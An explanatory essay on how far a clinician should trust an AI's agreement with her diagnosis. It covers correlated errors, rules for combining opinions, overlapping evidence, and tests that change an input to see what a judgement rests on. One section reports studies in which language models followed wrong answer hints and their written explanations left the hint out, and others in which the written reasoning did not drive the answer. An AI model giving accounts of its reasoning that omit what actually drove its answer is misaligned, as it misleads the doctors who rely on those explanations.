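The bottom row of the table shows that an agreement can leave the doctor less confident. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that requiring two positive tests usually raises the proportion of patients testing positive who are ill, but that this can fail if the tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between ill and healthy patients. Such a drop in confidence is probably rare for a doctor and an AI, since the AI would have to be more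 likely to agree with her when she is wrong than when she is right.

An AI may still be useful when its agreement gives a doctor no reason to be more confident in her suspicions. In the third row, the AI raises the same 90 false alarms as the doctor but finds 85 clots, while she finds only 80. Any patient whom it flags and she doesn't therefore has a clot, so she should consider its disagreement carefully.

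Fanshawe and colleagues also give real figures for two related tests. In Oxford, 1,309 patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive in 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9. Both tests were positive in 8 of the patients with cancer and 63 of the others, which gives a joint ratio of about 16.5. Multiplying the two tests' separate ratios would have given about 85. Of the patients with two positive results, 11% had cancer, but doctors who assumed the tests were independent would have expected about 40%.

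The example shows how far the simple product can overshoot, but it is weak evidence of the typical overshoot. It includes only ten cancers, and a repeat of one test presumably shares more errors with the original than a doctor shares with an AI.

Assuming independence is riskier when the disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive judgement makes the probability of disease 6.5%, and two independent ones make it 83.1%. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1 healthy person in 10,000. If both wrongly flag 11 in 10,000 instead, the probability after two positive judgements is 31%. The correlation between their false alarms is then only about 0.1, which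 a hospital could easily overlook.

The AI's agreement can be useful evidence even if the AI is less accurate than the doctor. In simulated data, Ling and colleagues found that a second test adds some value even when its sensitivity and specificity are both lower than the first test's, although dependence between the tests reduces that value.

### More than two possible answers

In these calculations, the only possible answers are "clot" and "no clot", but a doctor often faces a more open question, such as why a patient is short of breath. The number of possible wrong answers then strongly affects how far an agreement should raise confidence.

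Suppose two judges each choose between two possible answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so they agree in 52% of cases. The answer they agree on is right in 69% of those cases (36 ÷ 52).

Now suppose there are twenty wrong answers and a mistaken judge is equally likely to give any of them. Two mistaken judges will choose the same answer one time in twenty, so the judges agree on a wrong answer in 0.8% of all cases. When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time (36 ÷ 36.8).

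A case that both judges get wrong is a *shared error*, or double fault. Shared errors make up 16% of cases in both examples, but the rate of false confirmation, in which both judges give the same wrong answer, falls from 16% in one to 0.8% in the other. How far to trust an agreement on an open question therefore depends on both the rate of shared errors and how often the wrong answers match.

In medicine, two wrong diagnoses probably match quite often, because some are much more tempting than others. A doctor who misses a clot in the lung is more likely to diagnose pneumonia than a broken rib. Suppose that four-fifths of each judge's errors fall on one tempting diagnosis and the rest are spread evenly over the other nineteen. Each judge then gives the tempting diagnosis in 32% of cases, and both give it in about 10%. When they agree, they are right only about 78% of the time. The judges have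 not influenced each other, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, but when both are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis 64% of the time.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give a similar warning about their own rule for combining opinions. When there are many possible answers, the rule makes sense only if a person is equally likely to settle on any of the false ones. Their counterexample is two people calculating their shares of a restaurant bill. Someone might be nearly certain of $385 if the right answer is $386, but is much less likely to be if the right answer is $44. Wrong diagnoses also often resemble the right one.

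The comparison between 69% and 98% also slightly overstates the benefit of having more options, because part of the difference comes from having better judges and only part from wrong answers seldom coinciding. A judge who is right 60% of the time with two options is only slightly better than chance, since she is 1.5 times as likely to name an answer when it is correct as when it is wrong. With twenty equally likely wrong answers, she names a given diagnosis 60% of the time when it is correct and 2% of the time when another diagnosis is correct, a ratio of 30.

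For the woman with the swollen calf, the AI has only two possible outputs, so the number of alternatives adds no weight to a match on "pulmonary embolism likely". The match would be stronger evidence if the doctor asked a language model an open question and it named the same uncommon disease the doctor had in mind. It would be weaker if both named the diagnosis everyone thinks of first.

### When one party is far more accurate

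How much an agreement should raise someone's confidence depends on whose answer they already knew. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 66.5% of cases and both are wrong in 1.5%, so when they agree, they are right 97.8% of the time. Learning that they agree should therefore raise confidence from 70% to 97.8% for someone who knew only the doctor's answer, and from 95% to 97.8% for someone who knew only the AI's.

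The doctor who began with her own opinion goes from 70% to 97.8% on learning that the AI agrees. A colleague who saw the AI's answer first, and trusted it because he knew its record, goes from 95% to 97.8% on learning that the doctor agrees. Both end with the same confidence, but the doctor would have gained almost as much by simply adopting the AI's answer, which would have taken her to 95%.

The smaller rise still cuts the colleague's risk of being wrong from 5% to 2.2%, but it won't change which answer he accepts. When the clinician and the AI disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time, so he would accept its answer whether or not the clinician agreed.

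His small gain also depends heavily on independence. The cases that a very accurate system gets wrong may well be hard for everybody. Suppose the doctor is wrong about every case that the AI gets wrong, as well as many others. Then both are right in 70% of cases and both are wrong in 5%, so their agreement is right 93.3% of the time. That is still a large gain for the doctor, but the colleague should become slightly less confident on hearing that she agrees, because all of the AI's mistakes are among the cases on which they agree.

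### Agreement that justifies more confidence than either party had

Suppose a doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. A colleague of equal ability, working separately, is 96% confident of the same dose. If the first doctor averaged the two figures, her confidence would fall to 96.5% even though her colleague agreed with her. The philosopher David Christensen used this case to argue that she should become more confident.

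Easwaran and colleagues give a rule that has this result. If two people's degrees of confidence in a yes-or-no claim are *p* and *q*, each should move to

pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

For the two doctors this is 99.87%. The rule is simpler in odds, which only need to be multiplied. A confidence of 97% is about 32 to 1 and 96% is 24 to 1, so the combined odds are about 776 to 1. The dose is wrong only if two careful people both made an unlikely mistake. Easwaran and colleagues use *synergy* for cases like this, where learning other people's opinions rightly moves someone's confidence outside the range of all the opinions, including her own.

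Averaging also makes the result depend on the order in which a person hears the opinions. In one of their examples, somebody who is 30% confident meets one person at 50% and another at 80%. If she averages each time, she ends at 60% if she meets the person at 50% first, and at 52.5% if she meets the other first. With multiplication she ends at about 63% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that, given some neutral assumptions, multiplication is the only method on which the order makes no difference. This seems reasonable to require, because a doctor has the same information whether she looks at the AI's output before or after a colleague's report.

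However, the rule gives a badly wrong answer when applied carelessly to the embolism patients. The doctor's suspicion makes a clot 47% likely, and the AI's positive output alone makes it 49% likely. From these, the formula gives 46%, but the right answer is 88% if the errors are independent.

The formula fails here because it treats 50% as neutral. Where only 10% of patients have a clot, an estimate of 47% reflects strong evidence in favour of one. Both estimates also include the same 10% starting point, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing by the prior odds once corrects this. The doctor's odds are 8 to 9, the AI's are 8.5 to 9, and the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. This is synergy, since both individual estimates were below 50%.

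A high prior produces the opposite mistake. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny, who are each 80% confident that Saturday will be sunny. They may be repeating the local average, in which case their agreement is no evidence about Saturday, but the uncorrected rule would combine two of their estimates into 94% confidence. Similarly, a doctor and an AI might each report an 80% chance of disease in a clinic where 80% of patients have it, without having learned anything about the individual patient.

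*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) states more exactly when multiplying opinions amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own. In its example, two people privately toss the same coin, which may be biased, 20 times each. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If both initially considered every possible bias equally likely, multiplying their opinions about the bias gives exactly what one person would conclude from 20 heads in 40 tosses. Averaging their opinions gives a probability curve with two peaks, one around each person's own proportion of heads.

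Their result holds only if the two sets of evidence are independent given the true hypothesis, and both people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The other person must also have started with a flat prior, or with a known prior that can be divided out. This last condition matters for medical software. Given the same evidence about a patient, an AI with our example's sensitivity and specificity would report a 78% chance of a clot if its developers had set it up for a hospital where 30% of such patients have one, and 49% if they had set it up for a hospital where 10% do. A doctor who doesn't know which prior the system uses can't tell how much of its 78% comes from the evidence about her patient.

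Agreement should make the two doctors in the dosage case much more confident, even though they probably used the same chart. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a similar case and explain that shared evidence does not weaken the support from agreement there, because the evidence settles the answer and the only risk is a mistake in the calculation. Two people's mistakes can be independent even if they are doing the same calculation.

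Inconclusive evidence limits how far agreement can raise confidence. Suppose two weather forecasters study the same data. Each is 75% confident that the data support a 60% chance of rain and 25% confident that they support a 40% chance, so each puts the overall chance of rain at 55%. When they discover that they agree, they can be 90% confident that 60% is the correct reading, which raises their estimate of the chance of rain to 58%. However many equally good forecasters agreed, the estimate would not rise above 60%. The same limit applies to a doctor and an AI that study the same blurred scan.

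There is also no synergy if one party already has all of the other's evidence and more. If an AI has correctly taken into account everything the doctor knows about the patient, plus blood results she hasn't seen, she should adopt its estimate unchanged. Multiplying it by her own would count her evidence twice.

Double counting is just as easy with several people. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people who are each 60% confident of something share their opinions, and the multiplication rule moves both to 69%. A third person, who is 80% confident, then hears from both. If she treats their new opinions as independent, she reaches 95%, but the three original opinions justify only 90%. Giving each of the two new opinions half weight corrects the mistake in this case because the two people have fully shared their opinions. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula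 can handle partial dependence in general. The covariance terms handle it for yes-or-no judgements, but only for someone who has the data to estimate them.

### Counting shared evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* is treating two sources as independent when they partly repeat the same information. In the partly shared case above, a doctor who did this would be 88% confident that a patient had a clot when only 67% of such patients have one. Amin and colleagues ask when correlation neglect makes a doctor do worse with the AI than without it.

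Their main model deals with estimating a quantity, such as the pressure in a patient's lung arteries, rather than making a yes-or-no diagnosis. It assumes that there are many small clues to the true value, all equally informative and with independent errors. The doctor and the AI each average the clues they have. A source's *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, measures how informative it is. The prior has precision τ0, the doctor's clues τH, and the AI's clues τA.

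The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. It would be 1 in the note version of the embolism case and close to 0 in the tracing version. It would be somewhere in between for a risk score that used the doctor's two facts along with blood tests.

The model scores an estimate by its expected squared error, which Amin and colleagues call the loss. For the doctor alone, the loss is 1 ÷ (τ0 + τH). When she also receives the AI's estimate, she weights each source by its precision. That would be the best method if the AI's clues were all new to her, and she wrongly believes that they are. Her loss is then

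1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss she would have if the sources were independent. The second comes from their overlap. When two quantities have related errors, the variance of their sum includes twice the covariance of those errors. Here, that covariance is larger when the AI's clues repeat more of hers.

Suppose the doctor and the AI have ten clues each, eight of which are the same, and the prior is worth ten clues. We can then set all three precisions to 1, and λ is 0.8. Without the AI, the doctor's loss is 0.500. With the AI, the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1.6/9, so her loss rises to 0.511, which means the AI has made her estimates slightly worse.

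This happens even though the AI is as accurate as she is and has two clues she lacks. If she knew the overlap and allowed for it, her loss would fall to 0.474. Amin and colleagues show that, at least for squared error and similar measures, the net effect of an AI is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. Here the value is 0.026 and the penalty is 0.037.

The AI is also less useful than it could be because it gives her only an average. If it showed her the two clues she lacked, her loss would be 0.455, lower than the best she could achieve using its overall estimate.

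In the model, an AI always helps a doctor who neglects correlation if she already has less than half of its clues. If she has more than half, it helps only if its precision is greater than (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). In the example, the AI's precision is 1, which is below the threshold of 1.2, so it does not help her. A somewhat more precise AI with the same overlap would help her a little, but it would be more accurate alone than she would be with its help.

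Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work, not on the particular AI. If better systems gather more clues from the same pool, the proportions of new and redundant clues should stay roughly constant. This assumes that the system draws its clues at random from a fixed pool. They acknowledge that a new kind of sensor or a change in what doctors attend to could alter the overlap. For example, a text-based system could be given access to heart tracings.

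The threshold of one half is specific to this model and would be unsafe as a rule for hospitals. Nobody has yet measured λ for a doctor and a clinical AI in the way the model requires, and Amin and colleagues list this as future work. They assume that the doctor ignores the overlap completely but knows exactly how accurate both she and the AI are. Real doctors may be suspicious of the AI or overconfident in themselves, and either could reduce the weight they give to repeated evidence. The harm in the numerical example is also small, about 2% of the original loss.

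A more serious limitation is that the model assumes different clues have independent errors, so two parties with no clues in common can't be misled together. In the embolism case they can, since chronic lung disease could mislead both the doctor and the tracing system. Someone who estimated λ by listing each party's inputs would get zero and wrongly conclude that the two parties' errors are independent. The model also defines λ as the covariance between the two parties' errors divided by the variance of the doctor's errors. Calculating λ this way would reveal the problem, but it requires data on those errors.

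A doctor who knew exactly how her errors were related to the AI's, and how accurate it was, would never do worse for having its output. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows how her estimates vary with the AI's but is unsure how closely the AI's follow the truth. If she is confident that the AI's estimates follow the truth at least slightly, and that her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she can use the AI in a way that is certain to improve on her own estimates. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she has that guarantee only if the AI is good enough, or her own estimates are poor enough, to make up for the correlation.

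Byun and Wilder then found that people's errors on forecasting and social science questions correlated positively with those of language models. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. The questions were not clinical, so the correlation between a doctor's errors and a medical AI's could be larger or smaller. Still, the result suggests that independence is a poor default assumption for a doctor who consults a language model and has no figures for c1 and c0.

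## Finding out what each judgement rests on

A doctor with no figures on the errors she and the AI share can still investigate what each judgement is based on. The answers alone may not reveal this. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Cofini, Muselli and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT the case of a 32-year-old with fever, a past lymphoma, a history of unprotected sex, swollen glands in the groin and a genital ulcer. 529 Italian doctors then rated how far they agreed with each of its three suggested diagnoses. 89% agreed with the correct diagnosis, and 23% and 4% with the other two. Cofini and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can emulate human diagnostic reasoning.

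The ratings do not show what each judgement rested on, because nobody compared the reasons. A program that had only learned which disease most often appears near the words "genital ulcer" could have given the same answer as a specialist who had weighed an infection against a returning lymphoma. The doctors also saw the suggestions before rating them, so the 89% measures acceptance, and fewer might have named the disease unprompted. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the inference would be no stronger with a newer model. Cofini and colleagues warn that doctors and AI could share biases in unusual cases, but the study's one case was fairly typical, so it could not test this.

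A better procedure is to list the information the clinician and the AI system each had, change that information to see which parts affect each judgement, and only then compare what the two judgements rest on.

### What each party had to go on

The doctor's list should include things she would leave out of the notes, such as a remark from the ambulance crew or the clot she missed last month. The AI's list should include everything the software receives, even what nobody meant as evidence, such as the scanner mark, the time of the request and the wording of the question. If the AI is a language model, the hospital can save the exact text it sends to the model.

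These lists set an upper limit on what each judgement can rest on. A system that receives only the heart tracing cannot be repeating the doctor's note. But a system may also receive evidence that has no effect on its output. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test with 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. When the researchers removed the images, the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, except GPT-4o. It scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which was the more sensible response.

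*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for leading models. On every benchmark, having the images added less accuracy than the models reached without them. A small model trained only on questions and answers, without images, beat the leading models and human radiologists on chest X-ray questions that were not in its training data.

Much of this is probably a fault of the benchmarks, whose wording seems to reveal more than their designers realised. A doctor's question about her own patient may reveal less. Still, the results show that a model's output may not depend on the image supplied, even when it describes that image fluently. The models in *MIRAGE* confidently described details of pictures that did not exist.

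### Changing an input

To find out whether an input is an operative reason, one changes it, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the judgement changes. For the woman with the swollen calf, a hospital could delete "suspected embolism" from the note, crop the scanner mark out of the X-ray, or substitute another patient's normal heart tracing. A doctor on a busy shift can't do much of this, so the hospital should run these tests on old cases before it introduces the system.

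The test needs a control, because some systems give different answers to the same question. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting cited concepts changed the answer 23.3% of the time. They also asked each unaltered question ten times. The least consistent of their six models, a small medical one called OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of runs. Deletions changed its answer 28% of the time, about what we would expect if they had no effect. The most consistent model, MedGemma, gave the same answer in 96% of runs, yet deletions changed its answer 23% of the time, so the deleted concepts probably did matter.

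This also casts doubt on what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Deleting a cited concept changed the model's answer less often when the answer had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%), and they suggest that the model reached many of its correct answers through shortcuts. That may be true of some, but a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely both to be wrong and to change its answer after any deletion, and an easy question often contains several clues, any one of which is enough to answer it. Either of these would produce the same pattern without shortcuts.

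It also matters what the deletion removes. In Bolla and colleagues' example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect. A model cites five concepts, and deleting three of them changes its answer. However, two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are the model's own diagnosis and, in effect, the answer it chose. Since neither is a finding in the baby, we learn little from the changes about which findings the model relied on.

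The same test works on people. In an early example, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) compared how well radiologists and neural networks coped with altered images in breast cancer screening. It found significant differences between them, and warned that ignoring subgroups would have led to the wrong conclusions. For example, suppose an alteration hides one type of tumour from radiologists and another type from the network. Both might lose the same amount of accuracy overall, and somebody who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that both rely on the same features.

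### The reasons a language model writes down

High marks for a language model's written reasons do not show that those reasons produced its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, concludes that only an intervention can show this.

One test is to add a cue to a question and see whether the model mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the suggested answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

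Following the hint may have been reasonable, since a user who states the correct answer might well know it. It is more worrying that the explanation left the hint out, because the hint clearly influenced the answer and a doctor reading the explanation would have found only medical grounds. A doctor's suspicion in an admission note could act as a similar hint. But not every irrelevant cue influenced the models. When Afolabi and colleagues gave them worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models showed almost no tendency to choose B afterwards.

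When Afolabi and colleagues deleted steps from the models' reasoning, average accuracy fell slightly, by one to five percentage points, so the deletions did more harm than good overall. They report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they calculated the two rates on different questions. The improvement rate is a share of deletions on questions the model had got wrong, and the harm rate is a share of deletions on questions it had got right. GPT-5 had got only about 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so its high improvement rate involves very few answers. The rates are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the reasoning steps were useless or worse.

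In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, generating about 364,000 answers from fourteen models. They made changes to exam questions that a clinician would notice, such as negating a symptom, replacing "mild" with "severe", or altering the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

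In 72.9% of cases across the eleven models whose reasoning could be examined, the answer stayed the same and the written reasoning did not mention the edit. Two clinicians checked a sample of 197 edits and judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of them. The 72.9% therefore counts against the models only because the written reasoning omitted the edit, and even that is sometimes reasonable. For example, a doctor asked for the usual drug for mountain sickness might not mention the patient's age.

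Two further tests avoid this difficulty. In one, Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in the written reasoning and let the models continue from there. Accuracy barely changed for most models. In the other, they told nine of the models to answer without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as before. Together, the three tests are good evidence that the written reasoning contributed little to these answers.

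Xu and colleagues call such reasoning *decorative*, meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it *unfaithful*, which would mean that it misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful. If a model reaches "pulmonary embolism" in some unknown way and then correctly writes that the patient has a swollen calf and recently had an operation, the doctor can check both facts. But she shouldn't count them as the model's grounds when she decides how much weight to give its agreement.

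These figures may not apply to the systems that hospitals use now. The eleven models were all small, the other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a model may be able to answer an exam question correctly without any reasoning. On a difficult case, the written steps might matter more. The method is easier to apply to newer systems than the figures are. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a more exact version for models that interpret medical images. An editor changes one decisive detail in the model's reasoning, such as "left" to "right", so that anyone relying on that text alone would reach a different answer. If the model then gives the answer that the edited text implies, this is better evidence that the reasoning affects the answer than an unpredicted change would be.

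### Heat maps and sufficient sets

The most familiar tool for image classifiers is the heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) explains why heat maps are a poor guide to reasons. Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, and the map highlights the lower left of the mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system responded to it. But the map shows only where the influential pixels are. If the same area contains a surgical pen mark, the output may have depended on the mark instead.

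Heat maps are better at exposing a shortcut than at ruling one out. Something is probably wrong if the colour falls on a ruler beside the mole, but even when it falls on the mole, the system may be responding to something irrelevant within it. Chanda and colleagues also checked their heat maps by scrambling the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the output changed, which tests the map itself by altering an input.

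They then built a system that outputs its reasons in words. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with features from a standard list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the mole. The network learned to detect these features, and the system diagnoses melanoma whenever it finds at least two of the features listed for melanoma. The stated features therefore determine the diagnosis. This is a big improvement on an explanation added afterwards, although it leaves open what makes the network output "grey patterns".

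*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the network that predicts the diagnosis and the features separately. This change let the researchers train it on images without feature labels and improved its accuracy. But the displayed features apparently no longer determine the diagnosis, so a doctor has less reason to treat them as the grounds for it.

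Sonna and Grastien's minimal sufficient sets, which they call *abductive explanations*, are a more rigorous tool for systems that use a short list of facts. Suppose a program outputs "embolism likely" if a patient has a swollen leg and recent surgery, or a fast pulse and low oxygen. The woman has all four. Deleting any one of them doesn't change the output, but the abductive method finds both pairs.

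The doctor already knows about the leg and the surgery, and these two facts guarantee the program's output whether or not there is a clot. The output therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her, even though the program has a second, separate ground. She would learn more from seeing the pulse and the oxygen level than from the output. In general, if what a doctor already knows is enough to guarantee the AI's output, its agreement adds no information about her patient.

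Sonna and Grastien tested the method on simple models with yes-or-no features, and such an exhaustive check is probably impractical for a large image network. Their headline results are also hard to use. They report that models often reached correct diagnoses without relying only on "critical symptoms", but they identified those symptoms by searching the datasets, not by asking clinicians. In the breast cancer data, the supposedly critical signs are low values for texture and for dents in the outline of the cell nuclei, which suggests that the "positive" cases were the benign ones. The method was more informative on a survey of technology workers, where three models predicted who had sought mental health treatment. For two of them, the most frequently relevant feature was US citizenship, which may well predict who gets treatment but isn't a symptom.

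### Doctors' accounts of their own reasons

The reasons doctors give may also not be the ones they relied on, and asking for fuller explanations doesn't solve the problem. Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study gives some idea of how much doctors' explanations vary. Dermatologists diagnosed images of moles and chose the features that supported their diagnosis. The researchers scored the overlap between two lists by dividing twice the number of shared features by the combined length of the lists, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical lists. If one doctor chose three features and another chose two, with one in common, the score would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Pairs of dermatologists judging the same image averaged only 0.28.

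Some of these pairs presumably also disagreed about the diagnosis, which would lower the score. And two doctors can notice different things, so the figure doesn't show that either was mistaken about her own reasons. But it does show that one doctor's list is a poor substitute for "the clinical reasons" in comparing an AI with clinicians in general.

Tracking a doctor's eyes has the same limitation as a heat map. It can show where a dermatologist looked but not why, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 study. They also mention an earlier comparison by Kimeswenger and colleagues, in which pathologists and an AI prioritised different areas of tissue slides. The AI may have detected subtle signs of a tumour that people overlook, or it may have relied on something else.

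Changing the evidence is probably the best test here too. A hospital could give half of its doctors a written case with a swollen calf and the other half the same case with a normal calf, then compare how many in each half suspect a clot. This measures how much the calf matters to the group, though not to any particular doctor. At the bedside, a doctor can ask herself whether she would still suspect a clot if the calf were normal. Her answer is only another stated reason, but the question may remind her of the clot she missed last month.

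### Five kinds of agreement

Once the hospital has some idea of the operative reasons on both sides, it can classify the agreement.

| Grounds | Example | Effect on the doctor's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, same inference | The doctor and a risk score both count the calf and the operation | Guards against slips, but adds almost nothing about the patient |
| Same evidence, read differently | On one CT scan, the doctor follows the arteries and a classifier responds to the enlarged right side of the heart | Some support, but none against a fault in the scan itself |
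| Different, compatible evidence | The doctor relies on the calf, and the AI on the heart tracing | Usually the most support, unless one other illness could explain both |
| Incompatible grounds | The doctor relies on a clear X-ray, and the AI on a shadow in it | Little support, and possibly less confidence than before |
| One ground is a shortcut | The AI's output depends on the scanner mark | Almost no support |

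Incompatible grounds are easy to overlook when the answers match. Chanda and colleagues' 2024 data probably include examples. When their system classified a mole as harmless, its most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", a label for a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. A dermatologist might call the same mole harmless because it has only one pattern and one colour. It is hard to see how a mole could be that plain and also look like a melanoma. In such a case, the dermatologist should assume that they and the system disagree about what the mole looks like, and examine it again.

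Many agreements fall into more than one class. For example, a risk score may use the doctor's two facts as well as a blood result she hasn't seen. She should then classify only the blood result, since she has already counted the two facts.

She will also often be unsure which class applies, and even a small chance of a shortcut can be costly. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the doctor's suspicion made a clot 47% likely, and an AI with independent errors raised this to 88%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, for patients X-rayed in the emergency department, the AI's output depends only on the scanner mark and is therefore always positive. Otherwise it works as advertised, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The chance of a positive output is then

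- for a patient with a clot: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.895
- for a patient without one: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to about 2.4, and the chance of a clot after both have flagged the patient falls from 88% to 68%. Even a 10% chance that the AI uses the shortcut would lower it to 80%. The drop is this large because the shortcut adds far more false alarms than correct detections. Cropping the mark out of a few dozen old X-rays could remove most of this doubt and would cost the hospital very little.

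### When the AI gives the doctor's own reasons

Doctors seem to care much more about whether an AI agrees with them than about whether it has the same reasons. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to rate their trust in each of the system's diagnoses from 1 to 10. The average was 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when she did not. Among the cases of agreement, trust was slightly higher when the system's explanation overlapped more with the clinician's earlier one (a correlation of 0.087).

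The correlation was stronger, at 0.23, when the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma. When both thought the mole was harmless, it was slightly negative, at −0.1. Chanda and colleagues suggest this may be because many clinicians did not accept the "melanoma simulator" explanation. That explanation was common because one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images used it for most of the harmless moles, so the overlap may have depended partly on one person's labelling habits.

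Showing explanations as well as diagnoses raised the clinicians' trust by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but did not clearly improve their accuracy. Accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2025 study, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, but the dermatologists always saw them in a second round with the same images, so practice may account for some of the gain.

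The 2025 study also suggests that agreement discourages people from looking closely. Without explanations, dermatologists' eyes settled on an image 14.2 times on average when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 times when they disagreed. Easy images probably account for part of the difference, since they would produce both more agreement and less looking. But if agreement itself makes doctors look less closely, they will rarely discover that an AI agreed with them for a bad reason.

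Overlapping reasons have some value as evidence. If the AI's stated reason is the same black dots that the dermatologist noticed, and those dots really determine its output, the overlap reassures her that the AI is relying on a relevant feature and not on a ruler or a pen mark. But it also means that the AI's output is based on something she has already seen. The more its reasons match hers, the closer the agreement comes to the first class in the table.

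Developers face the same trade-off when they build the system. Chanda and colleagues trained their 2024 network to highlight the regions that dermatologists had marked, and they acknowledge that this may stop it from recognising patterns that people don't see. They think the trade-off is worthwhile in melanoma detection because doctors can verify familiar explanations. That is a reasonable choice for a system that doctors will supervise, but it makes the system less useful as a second source of evidence, and any overlap between its reasons and a dermatologist's is partly a result of the training.

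Bolla and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses several models to check an answer require them to agree on the supporting clinical concepts as well as the answer. Applied to a doctor and an AI, this rule would reject the agreement in the tracing version of the embolism case, which is the most informative of the three. The rule makes more sense when nobody can test the AI's grounds directly, because overlap with the doctor's reasons is then one of the few signs that those grounds are relevant. If the hospital has shown that the network's output changes with the heart tracing but not with the scanner mark, the doctor doesn't need the network to share her reasons.

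An AI's explanation may be most useful in practice when it overlaps only partly with the clinician's reasons. Suppose a dermatologist suspects melanoma because of black dots at the edge of a mole, and the AI lists the dots and also a grey pattern. She has already taken the dots into account, but she can look again for the grey pattern. If she finds it, she has a new piece of evidence that she can judge for herself, and she shouldn't count the AI's verdict as additional evidence. If she can't find it, the AI may have detected something too faint for her to see, or it may have made a mistake. She can't tell which from the explanation alone, and would need to know how often the system is right when it reports a grey pattern that dermatologists can't see.

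## Tracing errors the two may share before they interact

A doctor and an AI system can judge a patient separately, from different evidence, and still make the same mistake. Influence between them during the consultation is a separate problem. The cause of a shared mistake may be the labels on the AI's training data, inputs to the AI that carry traces of the doctor's suspicion, a guideline they both follow, or a case that would mislead almost anybody. A hospital can look for these causes before it has counted any shared errors.

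### Labels that clinicians wrote

Developers train medical image classifiers on large sets of labelled images, and the labels are often clinicians' opinions. Suppose the radiologists who label a set of lung scans tend to overlook small clots near the edge of the lung. They mark those scans "no clot", and training adjusts the network to give the same output. When a new patient has such a clot, the network and a radiologist with the same habit both miss it, and their agreement is falsely reassuring. Testing the network on more scans labelled by the same radiologists would not expose the problem. A network that did detect the small clots would score worse, because each correct detection would count as a false alarm.

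Only mistakes with a pattern carry over in this way. If the radiologists mislabel one scan in ten at random, because they are tired or press the wrong key, 90% of the labels for every kind of scan are still right. A network trained on enough of them will mostly learn the right answer, and may become more accurate than the people who labelled its data. Chanda and colleagues' 2024 melanoma system, by contrast, picked up one labeller's habit of calling many harmless moles "melanoma simulators".

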